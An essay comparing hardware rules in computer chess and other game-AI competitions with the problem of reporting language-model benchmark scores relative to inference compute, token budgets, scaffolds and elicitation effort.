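# Hardware rules in game AI competitions and what they teach about measuring AI capability relative to compute

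## What a game rating or a benchmark score measures

Chess engines are programs that play chess, and they have competed against one another in tournaments since 1970. A tournament's hardware rule sets which machines the engines may run on. The rule matters because an engine usually plays better on a faster machine, where it can calculate more before it has to move. People who test current AI models have a similar problem. A model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) depends on its inference compute, which is the computation it uses while working on a task, and on the tools and instructions the tester gives the model.

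The World Computer Chess Championship has set no limit on hardware since it began in 1974. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* reports that at that year's event in Vienna, the engine Komodo Dragon ran on a 64-core processor, Leela Chess Zero on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors, and Ginkgo on 128 processor cores plus one A100. Komodo Dragon won that event. The same week, Ginkgo won a second championship held on identical machines, and Ginkgo and Leela shared a speed championship. The different winners are weak evidence about the effect of hardware, because all three events ended in a tie for first place and every game among those three engines was a draw. Engines so close in strength could easily produce different winners on any hardware.

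Rating lists are more informative, because their compilers can print the machine next to the program. The Swedish group SSDF does this, so each of its ratings applies to a program on a particular machine. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) includes Stockfish 9 twice, at 3484 on a 3.6 GHz processor and at 3444 on an older 2.4 GHz one.

### The Elo scale

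Those figures are Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The scale turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of the score between them. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, then for that player

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as nothing. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64 points from 100 games. For a gap of 200 points the power is 10^(−0.5), about 0.32, and the expected score is 0.76. The two copies of Stockfish 9 are 40 points apart, which predicts a little over 22 points from 40 games. When the SSDF played them against each other for 40 games, the copy on the faster machine took 23.5. (The error margins on the two ratings, roughly 25 to 30 points either way, overlap, so nobody should read the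 40 points as a precise value for the faster chip.)

The formula uses only the rating difference *d*. If every player on a list gained 1,000 points, every prediction would stay the same, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of opponents that produced it. Stockfish's developers give this as one reason they cannot name a single rating for their engine. They also point to the time limit, the starting positions and the frequency of draws. In their example, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. The many draws hold its score to 58.5 out of 100, which the formula converts to a rating gap of about 60 points.

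A careful rating list therefore includes the conditions under which the engines played. CCRL, a volunteer group that rates chess engines, uses a time control (the limit on each side's thinking time) equivalent to 40 moves in 15 minutes on a particular Intel processor. It forbids engines to think during the opponent's turn. With some exceptions, it gives all engines in a match the same amount of hash, the memory that stores results for positions already examined. Engines that need a graphics card get a longer label. For example, one entry in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) is "Lc0 0.32.1 RTX 5050 BT4-it332", which gives the program version, the graphics card and the neural network.

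### Search on CPUs and on GPUs

An engine picks a move by looking ahead. Each position it examines is a node, and each move by one side is a ply. In the simplest method, minimax, the engine tries every move it has, then every reply, and so on down to a chosen depth. It scores each final position by how good it looks for White, then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest. If time remains, it starts again one ply deeper. To find a forced mate in five moves, it must search nine plies, five by the winning side and four by the losing side.

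The number of positions grows too fast for an engine to search them all. With 30 legal moves at each turn, eight plies lead to about 656 billion final positions. An engine that examines five million nodes per second would need a day and a half to search them, and nearly four years for ten plies. Engines therefore skip most of the tree. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative, which saves work without changing the result. Modern engines also cut or shorten lines that only look poor, and search checks and other forcing moves more deeply. Stockfish's developers estimate that version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply at high depth. At that rate, a search of fifty plies takes around 640 million nodes, or two minutes at the same speed. However, Stockfish misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. The same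 reported depth can therefore represent quite different amounts of search in different engines.

Nodes per second is also hard to interpret. In the test positions of *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 11 searched about 7.5 million nodes per second and Stockfish 12 about 4.6 million. Stockfish 12 was slower because its developers had added a small neural network, which takes longer to evaluate each position but does so more accurately.

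That network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor (CPU) in less than a millionth of a second. A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once, which is useful only when the work arrives in large batches. Alpha-beta search doesn't readily produce such batches, because each result affects what the engine should look at next. The other family of engines uses a different search and a much bigger network. Sadmine and co-authors contrast Stockfish's "relatively simple and shallow" network with the deep one in AlphaZero, the chess program of the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as taking in a position and returning a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly follows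 a sequence of moves from the current position. At each step it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as likely, and that have led to good estimates so far. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave note that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, has since adopted transformers, the type of network behind language models.

AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero still won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It scored 64 points out of a possible 100, which corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo.

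AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish in both matches, but the size of its lead depended on the match conditions. In the first match, AlphaZero had four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Stockfish had 64 threads (parallel streams of work on a CPU), one gigabyte of hash, and a fixed minute for each move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the hash was far too small for that many threads and that the fixed minute made Stockfish's time management useless, since an engine normally saves time for critical positions. In 2018 DeepMind reported a longer match against a newer Stockfish with 44 cores, 32 gigabytes of hash, and three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. By the formula, that is a gap of about 52 points, half the earlier one. Because the Stockfish version and several other conditions changed at once, no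 one can say how much each contributed.

There is no agreed way to equate CPU and GPU hardware. A forum member who answered Ham's *Leela Hardware Question* (2025) measured about 8,700 nodes per second for Leela with a large network on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Stockfish searches millions of nodes per second, but each Leela node involves far more calculation. The Top Chess Engine Championship currently allows up to 512 CPU threads for Stockfish and provides eight RTX 5090 cards for Leela. Rebel (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, quotes those championship figures and asks whether the match is fair. Equalising the price of the machines, their electricity use or the time on the clock would each handicap the engines differently.

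### Tokens, effort and scaffolds

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task, is the nearest thing to a chess clock in AI evaluation. Evaluators count it in different ways. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts everything the model reads and writes, including the reasoning it produces before it answers. The study notes that published evaluations variously limit output tokens, turns or hours, and that these limits had to be converted before they could be compared. Counting all tokens rather than only output makes a large difference for agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools. An agent that rereads 100,000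 tokens of its own history at each of 100 steps uses ten million tokens, though it may write very little.

Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long their reasoning runs before each reply. McFadyen and colleagues set it high, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, a limit separate from the overall token budget. Two tests with the same overall budget can therefore differ in how much reasoning the model does at each step.

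A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, retries and instructions. In the AISI study, all models in the main experiment shared one scaffold. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older turns with a summary. It let a model submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in one version of the experiment it told the model whether each answer was correct. Like hash size and time management in chess, these choices affect the result, but an outsider would hardly think to ask about them. Telling the model whether each answer is correct is also generous, because a programmer with a good set of tests can give that kind of feedback but a patient with a medical question can't.

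*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) shows how much a scaffold can change a score. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Part of that gap may come from knowledge of the benchmark built into the scaffolds, since the leading ones often include separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

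A tester must also decide whether to use the budget for one serial attempt or several parallel ones. A serial attempt is one long run in which the model can explore and repair its mistakes. Parallel attempts are shorter runs, each from a fresh start, and they raise the chance that at least one succeeds. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using the chess rating formula. Each "player" is an agent with a particular token budget, so the same agent at 10 million and at 100 million tokens counts as two players. The player with the better solution to a task wins the "game".

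The rating gained from parallel attempts can be calculated directly. Suppose one side makes *n* independent attempts at a task and the other makes *m*, all with the same system. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n+m). Under the Elo formula, this is a gap of 400 × log10(n/m), or 400 points for ten times as many attempts. A long serial run is worth extending as long as it gains rating faster than this. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues found that dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using a single long session and 355 points higher than using ten short ones. The best division varies from task to task.

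The calculation also assumes there is a way to pick out the best attempt. The puzzle had an automatic scorer, but many tasks don't. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that parallel attempts were of limited use because the models often failed to choose the right answer from those they had produced. Longer serial runs also stopped helping after a point.

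Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework, which lists fine-tuning (further training on the ability in question), better prompts, teams of several agents, and tools as methods. Romstad's complaint about the AlphaZero match was in effect that the testers had not elicited Stockfish's best play. For dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at an effort "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out", but concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop, because further improvement is always possible. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or too little effort at elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends checking whether performance is still rising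 when the budget runs out, an easy way to spot a score that is only a lower bound.

A ranking can mislead readers if the report leaves out the token budget. In an invented example, system A solves 50 of 100 tasks with one million tokens per task and 54 with ten million. System B solves 40 and 65 tasks at the same budgets. A leads by ten tasks at the smaller budget, and B leads by eleven at the larger one. If each system's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, B overtakes A at about three million tokens. Both rankings are correct, because which system is better depends on the budget.

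Competition organisers and AI evaluators have dealt with this in five ways. Some competitions have open hardware, which means entrants can bring any machine and the strongest combination of program and machine wins. Others use a uniform platform, with every entrant on identical machines. Compilers of rating lists often adjust the thinking time so that slow and fast machines do about the same amount of work. Some AI evaluators publish a capability curve, which plots performance against the compute, money or time spent, rather than a result at a single budget. Others, chiefly those worried about misuse, test at the highest budget and effort that a real user could be expected to reach.

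## The case for letting entrants use any hardware

Robert Hyatt wrote Cray Blitz, an engine that won the World Computer Chess Championship on a Cray supercomputer. When the organisers limited hardware for the 2009 championship, he bluntly defended the old rule allowing any machine. Posting as "bob" in the TalkChess forum thread *WCCC 2009*, he wrote that the championship had never been meant to find the best program on equal machines, since rating lists do that better and at less expense. Rogers disagreed in the same thread, arguing that nobody could know which program was best until all of them used identical hardware and identical opening books (stored opening moves). Hyatt replied that the goal was to find the strongest combination of program and machine.

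The point about rating lists is a good one. Dann Corbit, another forum member, answered Rogers with the number of games behind three of them: 120,000 for the SSDF, 155,000 for CCRL and 297,000 for CEGT, a similar group. A championship gives each engine about ten. If two engines are equally strong and draw half their games, luck will typically move the score over eleven games by about 1.2 points either way, which corresponds to about 75 Elo. Eleven games are too few to reliably identify the strongest program, but they are also too few to reliably identify the strongest combination of program and machine, which weakens Hyatt's argument too. His other argument, about what programmers have a reason to work on, doesn't have this problem.

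### Why extra processors need better software

A faster chip speeds up any engine, but extra processors help only if the programmer has written a parallel search, which divides the work among them. Dividing the work is difficult with alpha-beta pruning, because a processor that starts on one move before another has finished searching a better one will examine positions that a single processor would have skipped. Processors inside one computer can share a hash table and so use each other's results. The separate computers in a cluster have to send those results over a network, which is slow.

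Hyatt argued that a hardware limit would waste the work of everyone who had developed a parallel search and reward those who hadn't bothered. In a thread where chessfurby had protested against the limit (*WCCC 2009*), Hyatt said his own engine ran about six times as fast on eight cores as on one. The engine Rebel had no parallel search, so it would have run no faster on forty cores. Hyatt was willing to accept equal hardware, and offered to vote for it if every entrant got a cluster of five eight-core machines.

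Richard Pijl, who wrote the engine The Baron, also argued that it is nonsense to limit the hardware in a competition about software, because the main investment is in the software and using more than two cores well is not trivial. One forum member who had supported the limit said Pijl's post changed his mind.

Defenders of open hardware also appealed to history. In another thread, called *WCCC 2009*, Hyatt asked where computer chess would be without programs such as Belle and Deep Thought, which ran on specially built machines. A programmer in the same thread pointed out that the limit would ban Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He or she doubted that anyone would have built it under such a rule. That is hard to test, and IBM, which built Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, may have cared very little about the computer championship's hardware rule.

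### The eight-core dispute

The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which ran the championship, once held separate events for microcomputers. It merged them with the open championship in 2002, when programs on ordinary PCs were already winning nearly everything. The single open event caused little trouble for a few years.

At the 2008 championship in Beijing, entrants' machines ranged from a Nokia phone to a 40-core cluster. ICGA's *16th World Computer Chess Championship* lists the results. The phone lost all nine games. Rybka, which already led the rating lists, ran on the cluster and won with 8 points out of 9. Hiarcs came second with 7 points on eight cores, ahead of Junior on twelve and Cluster Toga on twenty-four. Falcon, on two cores, scored as many points as Jonny on sixteen.

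People disagreed about how much the cluster had helped. Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, told ChessBase (2008) that it played about 100 Elo better than Rybka on a single eight-core machine. Lukas Cimiotti, who built the cluster, put the gain at 80 to 90, in answers that a forum member copied into the thread *Leveling The Playing Feild*. Hyatt thought even that was impossible. He had studied the analysis that Rybka printed during a later game against his engine Crafty. When Crafty captured Rybka's queen, Rybka had only one way to recapture, but the printout also showed long analyses of other moves, all of which lost a queen. Hyatt concluded that the cluster divided the legal moves among its five computers, which searched them separately, so four of the five were doing useless work. He had tried that method on the Cray and never got a speed-up of more than 1.5 times, whereas he thought a gain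 of 100 Elo would take about four times the speed. He couldn't check, because the cluster version was not on sale.

If the cluster really added the full 100 rating points, it would have raised Rybka's expected score against an equal opponent from 0.50 to 0.64 per game, or by about 1.3 points over nine games. The gain would have been smaller against weaker opponents. Rybka won the title by one point, so the cluster may have decided the championship, but Rybka could easily have won without it.

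In December 2008 the ICGA's president, David Levy, announced that entrants in the next championship could use no more than eight cores. In *Times They Are A Changing*, he complained that programmers were seeking ever more cores and wrote, "One should not be able to buy the title in this way." He chose eight because shops sold eight-core machines, and promised to review the limit every year. Owners of bigger machines could play in a separate open tournament at the Computer Olympiad, the ICGA's annual event for many games, but its winner would not be world champion.

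Levy also left hardware unlimited in Go and several other games, where programs had not yet reached the level of the human champions and the ICGA wanted the fastest possible progress. Chess programs had reached that level, so the aim in chess was now to find out which program was best. This argument is more careful than the one about buying the title, because Levy accepts that open hardware encourages progress and claims only that chess no longer needed that kind of progress.

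Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs, gave the fullest defence of the limit in a statement that CThinker quoted in *ICGA Forum* in order to attack it. Uniacke wrote that if most entrants have almost no chance, the event is a procession and not a competition. He said that in the last two tournaments his hardware had been faster than most rivals' but about five times slower than some, and that selling chess software brought in too little money to keep up. He was willing to give up his advantage over the slower entrants, and he compared the limit to the technical rules of Formula 1.

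CThinker answered that Formula 1 restricts its cars for safety, not to make the teams equal, and listed team budgets from $46 million to $446 million. Uniacke had also blamed the hardware race for the cancellation of a tournament in Paderborn. Vincent Diepeveen, a Dutch programmer, thought it was cancelled because the organisers had picked a bad date, between Christmas and New Year.

Participants also argued over who could get hold of a large machine. Hyatt said he had never bought a Cray and that companies and universities would lend machines to amateurs who asked. An opponent imagined writing to a manufacturer as an unknown amateur to ask for the use of its new $500,000 server. Hyatt replied that he was dead serious and named two programmers who had done much the same. Both had strong engines, however, and Hyatt conceded that this helps. A newcomer with a mediocre engine and a good idea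 for parallel search would have had a harder time.

Harvey Williamson, who also spoke for Hiarcs, raised the interests of customers in a thread where Spock had taken the other side in *The Fate of Future WCCC's*. Zappa had won the 2005 title on fast 64-bit hardware. Williamson said people bought it and then found it mediocre on their own 32-bit computers. Hyatt had little sympathy, and said nobody expects a Ford from a dealer to perform like one in a NASCAR race.

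### What counts as eight cores

The limit was hard to define. Some Intel chips use hyperthreading, which makes one physical core appear to software as two "logical" cores. Levy's *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC (updated)* (2009) allowed eight logical cores on a single motherboard. In Yar's thread, *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC*, Hyatt asked whether he could bring a machine with eight physical cores that could appear as sixteen. The ICGA later relaxed the rule to permit hyperthreading and small clusters. Chess Daily News' *Report from the 17th World Computer Chess Championship* recounts that Rybka's team did not hear about the change, and that Cimiotti bought an expensive Xeon workstation when he would have preferred to join two cheaper four-core machines.

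A limit on cores is also a poor way to limit spending. Diepeveen calculated that a second-hand machine with sixteen slower AMD cores would cost about $2,500. The rule banned that machine but allowed eight-core Intel machines that he priced at about €10,000. He compared their power by adding up clock speeds, which is crude because different chips do different amounts of work per cycle. Rajlich thought the rule combined the faults of loose and strict limits. In his report for ChessBase's *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* (2009), he wrote that loose limits encourage innovation and strict ones make a tournament cheap to enter, while the eight-core limit ruled out clusters of ordinary parts and still favoured costly workstations.

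These are objections to the number and the unit. A supporter of equal machines could agree with all of them.

### Two events in Pamplona, and then two titles

The ICGA held a limited-hardware championship and an unlimited tournament in Pamplona in May 2009. Rybka won the limited championship on eight cores with 8 points out of 9, a point and a half ahead of Junior, Shredder and Deep Sjeng. It also won the unlimited tournament, scoring 5 out of 5 on a 52-core cluster, while Deep Sjeng came third with 56 cores. (The ICGA later disqualified Rybka for reasons unrelated to hardware.) In a test match, Rybka on the new cluster had beaten Rybka on a four-core machine with 37 wins, 25 draws and 2 losses, a gap of 213 Elo. Rybka's developer, Vasik Rajlich, expected that gap to shrink a little with more games.

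The extra hardware noticeably improved Rybka's play but did not change who won. Attendance did not rise under the limit either, as ten engines had entered in Beijing and ten entered the limited event in Pamplona. Hyatt had also predicted that active competitors would choose the unlimited tournament and let the championship die, but only six engines entered the unlimited tournament. Chess Daily News attributed this to the limited event offering the more prestigious title, which seems right. Hyatt himself stayed at home for reasons that no hardware rule would have changed. In the thread *The Fate of Future WCCC's*, he lists the cost of travel, ten days away from teaching, and an extra charge for programmers who sent somebody else to operate their engine.

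The participants discussed the rule in Pamplona. H.G. Muller, a programmer who was there, described the meeting in a post that Hyatt quoted in the thread *Maybe you should try single-core next year*. Supporters of a limit said that only two or three teams could afford really large clusters, and that work on clusters took programmers away from improving the engine on a single processor, which is what most users would benefit from. Opponents said that clusters were a major innovation that the championship ought to reward. Muller wrote, with a winking face, that everyone else came to support the limit when someone mentioned that Rybka might not return if it stayed.

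The ICGA then surveyed every team that had played since 2004. Levy had said in December that most participating programmers wanted the eight-core limit he had introduced. The results, which Coulom posted to the forum in *Announcement ICGA Events 2010*, did not support this. Of the 20 teams that ranked the options clearly, 10 preferred no limit, 6 preferred identical machines and only 4 preferred the eight-core limit. Levy pointed out that the teams were evenly split between no limit and some kind of limit. The survey excluded programmers who had stayed away from all of the past six championships, so it could not show what would have brought them back.

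In 2010 the ICGA returned the World Computer Chess Championship to open hardware and added a World Chess Software Championship, played on identical machines. By the time of an ICGA announcement that year, 14 engines had entered the open championship, though the turnout may partly reflect the organisers' offer of €1,000 each to ten teams for travel. The two titles lasted until 2024, when the ICGA held the championship for the last time.

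### The range of machines in 2022

The 2022 entry list shows how widely hardware can vary under an open rule. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* gives the hardware and scores below.

| Engine | Hardware | Points from 8 games |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon | 64-core AMD Threadripper | 5.5 (won the play-off) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 8 Nvidia A100 GPUs | 5.5 |
| Ginkgo | 128 AMD cores and 1 Nvidia A100 GPU | 5 |
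| Shredder | "64 ARM CPU" | 4 |
| The Baron | 64-core AMD Threadripper | 0 |

ChessBase (2022) estimated that Leela's system cost at least $200,000 to $300,000. Shredder may have used much cheaper hardware. Its "64 ARM CPU" could mean 64 cores or one 64-bit chip, and ChessBase repeated an unconfirmed rumour that it had run on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, as a joke about the arms race.

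The Baron is the most useful entry for judging the open rule. Richard Pijl, who wrote it, had argued in 2008 that software was the main investment. The Baron ran on a 64-core Threadripper, as the winner did, but lost every game. Pijl had done almost no work on it for three years. With only five entrants, the result is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if he was right. It also suggests that an expensive machine will not win the title for a neglected engine, though it might for one of several engines of nearly equal strength.

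### Mathematics results without a common budget

AI developers often present results much as entrants do in the open championship, using as much compute as they like to show what the whole system can do. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems and two sessions of four and a half hours. Both systems solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. They kept to the students' time limit, but neither company stated how much compute it had used. A time limit alone does little to restrict compute, because a developer can run many machines at once. Google DeepMind said that its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several solutions in parallel. The company had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad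 questions.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained on the social network Mathstodon that month why such scores are hard to compare. He imagined changing the rules for a team of six human students. The team leader might give them several days instead of a few hours, or let them use textbooks and the internet. The students might work on each problem together, with hints from the leader when they got stuck. The leader might submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that would not win a bronze medal under the normal rules might now reach gold. Tao advised being wary of comparing AI systems with one another, or with the students, unless somebody other than the competing teams had set the test conditions.

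Google's Deep Think soon provided a counterpart to Williamson's story about Zappa. When Google released it to subscribers in August 2025, the company said the gold-medal version took hours to reason through a hard problem. The version on sale was faster and reached bronze level on the same Olympiad problems. Hyatt would presumably have said nobody should be surprised. But a customer who had read only the July announcement couldn't have known how much of the score depended on those hours.

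OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 are a much larger example. "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts" (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error. An unreleased model wrote the papers. "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Readers therefore know that people gave the model little help on most problems, which addresses one of Tao's worries, but they don't know how long it worked on each problem or how many attempts it made. Because this wasn't a contest, no second system worked through the same list on the same budget.

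Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what it cost or who else entered. Anyone can check it without knowing what machine produced it, and about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer do the checking, according to the Xena Project (November 2026). This makes the case for unlimited resources stronger in mathematics than it ever was in chess, where a title only ranks one entrant above others on a particular day and a rival can always complain that the machines were unequal. Levy left Go unlimited because a cap on resources only gets in the way when the aim is to do something nobody has done before, and the same reason applies to mathematics.

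A proof does not show how reliably a system could produce another one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of fifty. If its developer runs 200 independent attempts, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and an automatic proof checker can pick it out. A second model that solves the problem every time could produce exactly the same proof, but a user who can pay for only one attempt would have just a 2% chance of getting a proof from the first model.

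The same proof therefore doesn't show who else could afford such a result, or which of two systems would do better for the same money. OpenAI's 372 problems show that its model can do a great deal of new mathematics. To find out whether it is better value than a competitor's model, someone would have to give both models the same problems and budget, and count failures as well as successes.

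## The case for giving every entrant the same machine

Many game competitions arrange that sort of comparison by supplying the machines themselves. The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Suppose an engine's rating is the sum of what the program contributes, *P*, and what the machine adds, *H*. Engine A's lead over engine B is then

(P_A − P_B) + (H_A − H_B)

and a match result gives only the total. On identical machines the second bracket is zero, so whatever lead remains comes from the programs, apart from luck. This assumes that the machine adds as much to one program as to the other, and most of the trouble with identical machines starts there.

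Ratings of the chess engine Arasan show how useful a fixed machine can be. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists version 23.4 at 3439 on the older of the Swedish group's two test machines, 202 points above version 21.2 on the same machine. Only the program had changed, so it must account for the gap. Version 23.4 reached 3524 on the newer machine, so the better hardware was worth about 85 points, though this figure is rough because the version had played only 160 games there. A tester who had tried only the old version on the old machine and the new version on the new one would have found a gap of 287 points, with no way to tell how much of it came from the program and how much from the hardware.

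Supplying the machines also lets organisers run as many games as they have time for. In 2017 the StarCraft contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, ran for two weeks on 14 virtual machines, and each of its 28 programs played 2,970 games. Over that many games, luck typically moves a win rate by about one percentage point. By contrast, each engine in the Pamplona chess championship played nine games. Poker needs even more games than StarCraft because so much depends on the cards. For the second poker competition of the AAAI, an AI society, the University of Alberta provided 34 months of computer time so that each program could play millions of hands. Nobody could borrow a supercomputer for that long, and anyone who wanted to repeat the result would have to borrow it again.

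### The World Chess Software Championship

The dispute over the eight-core limit led to a second chess title in 2010, the World Chess Software Championship, for which the host lent the computers. ICGA's *Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2010) required the two computers in each game to match "so far as is possible" in number of cores, processor speed and memory. A single entry fee, €25 for amateurs and €500 for professionals, covered both this event and the open championship.

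An amateur could therefore compete for a world title without owning or borrowing a fast machine. But the flight to Kanazawa, Japan, still cost money, and the fee doubled for a team that didn't send one of its developers. The trip might have deterred a programmer with a good engine but little money more than the hardware did, which limits the argument from cost.

Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, compared with an hour and 45 minutes plus the same increment in the open championship. An engine that did better in one event than the other might therefore have benefited from the different thinking time rather than the different machine.

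Even on identical machines, results depended on more than the engine. *The future of computer chess tournaments*, a report on the 2023 events, describes the opening book as one of the major factors separating entrants in both championships. A team with a well-prepared book could win the software title with a slightly weaker engine. For CCRL's rating list, testers isolate the engine further by switching off engines' own books, using general ones of at most 12 moves a side, and forbidding engines to learn from one game to the next.

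### Reference machines on the rating lists

The SSDF adopts a new standard machine every few years and keeps the thinking time the same. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, the two programs run on separate PCs, and each gets two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) describes the six standard PCs so far, from the earliest, a 90 MHz Pentium with 8 to 16 megabytes of memory, to the latest, an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X with 16 gigabytes. A program that moves to a newer PC gets a new entry, and its old rating stays on the list.

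The SSDF played programs on the Ryzen against programs on older machines, because ratings from a separate Ryzen pool could not have been compared with the older ones. The forum thread *In case you missed it* reproduces the record of the first program on the Ryzen, Komodo 11.01, which beat Komodo 9.1, running on the older Intel Q6600, by 25.5 to 18.5. The Elo formula converts that score to a gap of 400 × log10(25.5/18.5), or 56 Elo points, so this match alone would place Komodo 11.01 that far above Komodo 9.1's existing rating. But if half of the 44 games were draws, luck would typically move that figure by nearly 40 points, so the SSDF has to combine matches against several older opponents.

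The Chessprogramming Wiki records that the SSDF also lowered every rating on its list by 49 points and then by 23 more in 1985, and by about 20 in 1986, to bring the list into line with human ratings. These changes left the gaps between programs the same.

CCRL's volunteers test engines at home on whatever computers they own, so they can't all use the same machine. They adjust the clock instead. CCRL's first reference machine had an AMD Athlon 64 3800+ processor, and its standard time limit there was 40 minutes for 40 moves. Each tester ran a fixed speed test with the engine Crafty, which took 48 seconds on the reference machine. The time limit on any other computer followed from a simple formula:

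minutes for 40 moves = 40 × (seconds for the Crafty test) / 48

A computer that needed 55 seconds to finish the test got 46 minutes. At one point the fastest computer in the group, an overclocked Core 2 Duo, finished in 28 seconds and got about 23 minutes. Everyone had to use the same copy of Crafty, because another version might have been a little faster or slower.

The test ran on a single core even when the computer had several. Kirill Kryukov, who runs the CCRL forum, explained that an engine able to use more cores should keep that advantage in its rating. CCRL therefore corrects for the speed of each core and prints the number of cores in the engine's label. Hyatt would have approved only of letting engines keep the advantage of extra cores, since that rewards the programmer who has written a good parallel search.

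CCRL has changed its reference machine twice with little disruption. In January 2007 it moved to a dual-core Athlon that had the same Crafty result as the old machine, so all the time limits stayed the same. The present reference is an Intel i7-4770K, with Stockfish 10 as the speed test and a nominal limit of 15 minutes instead of 40. The games probably changed very little. Before the switch, the owner of a Q6600 needed 32 minutes to match the official 40, and a tester with an overclocked i7 of the same generation as the new reference was already using 15, as Graham Banks mentioned in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*.

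The i7-4770K went on sale in 2013. It was still the reference processor in May 2026, when CCRL (2026) counted 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs on its list for fast games. Its age doesn't matter, because testers use it only as a unit of measurement.

### Time limits and penalties in other games

A chess engine that takes too long loses on time, but a slow program in StarCraft, a war game that runs continuously, can also hold up the game for its opponent. Organisers therefore limit the time for each frame, the smallest step in which the game advances. Under the StarCraft AI Competition's *Revised Rules* for the 2011 AIIDE contest, each program had sole use of a PC in an undergraduate laboratory, with an Intel E8500 processor and four gigabytes of memory, and was asked to reply within 42 milliseconds, the length of a frame at the game's usual speed.

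The harder question was how much lateness to forgive. An organiser, foofoo (2011), in *timing restrictions*, first proposed to disqualify slow programs, then softened the proposal within the hour after talking to colleagues. The published rules were milder again. A later contest at the IEEE Conference on Games took over the AIIDE rules with some changes, given in GIST CILab's *2023 Rules* (2023). A program incurred the penalty as soon as it reached any one of these limits:

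| Rules | Frames over 10 seconds | Frames over 1 second | Frames over the short limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2011 | 1, ignoring the opening frame | 5 | 50 over 42 ms | Disqualification |
| Second draft, 2011 | 2 | 10 | 200 over 42 ms | Loss of the game |
| Published rules, 2011 | 2 | 10 | 200 over 55 ms | Loss of the game |
| IEEE contest, 2023 | 1 | 10 | 320 over 55 ms | Loss of the game; disqualification if slow too often |

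The published 2011 time limits were generous. A program could take just under a second on each of 199 frames without losing on time, which gave it more than three minutes of extra computing time in a game of at most an hour. It could also spend unlimited time on one frame. The 2023 rules removed that last allowance by making a program lose if any single frame took over ten seconds.

General Video Game AI, a contest in which one program has to play many different arcade games, is much stricter. GVG Framework's *Planning Track Specifications* (2018) allows each program one second to start up and 40 milliseconds for each move. A program that takes too long to start is disqualified from that level. If it answers a move after 40 to 50 milliseconds, its character does nothing for that turn, and if it takes longer than 50, it loses the game with a score of −1,000. The extra ten milliseconds allow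 for honest miscalculations, and a programmer who deliberately aims for 50 can be disqualified from the whole competition. Intent is hard to prove, though a program that regularly answered in 49 milliseconds would look suspicious. Using the extra time also has limited value, because the character loses its move.

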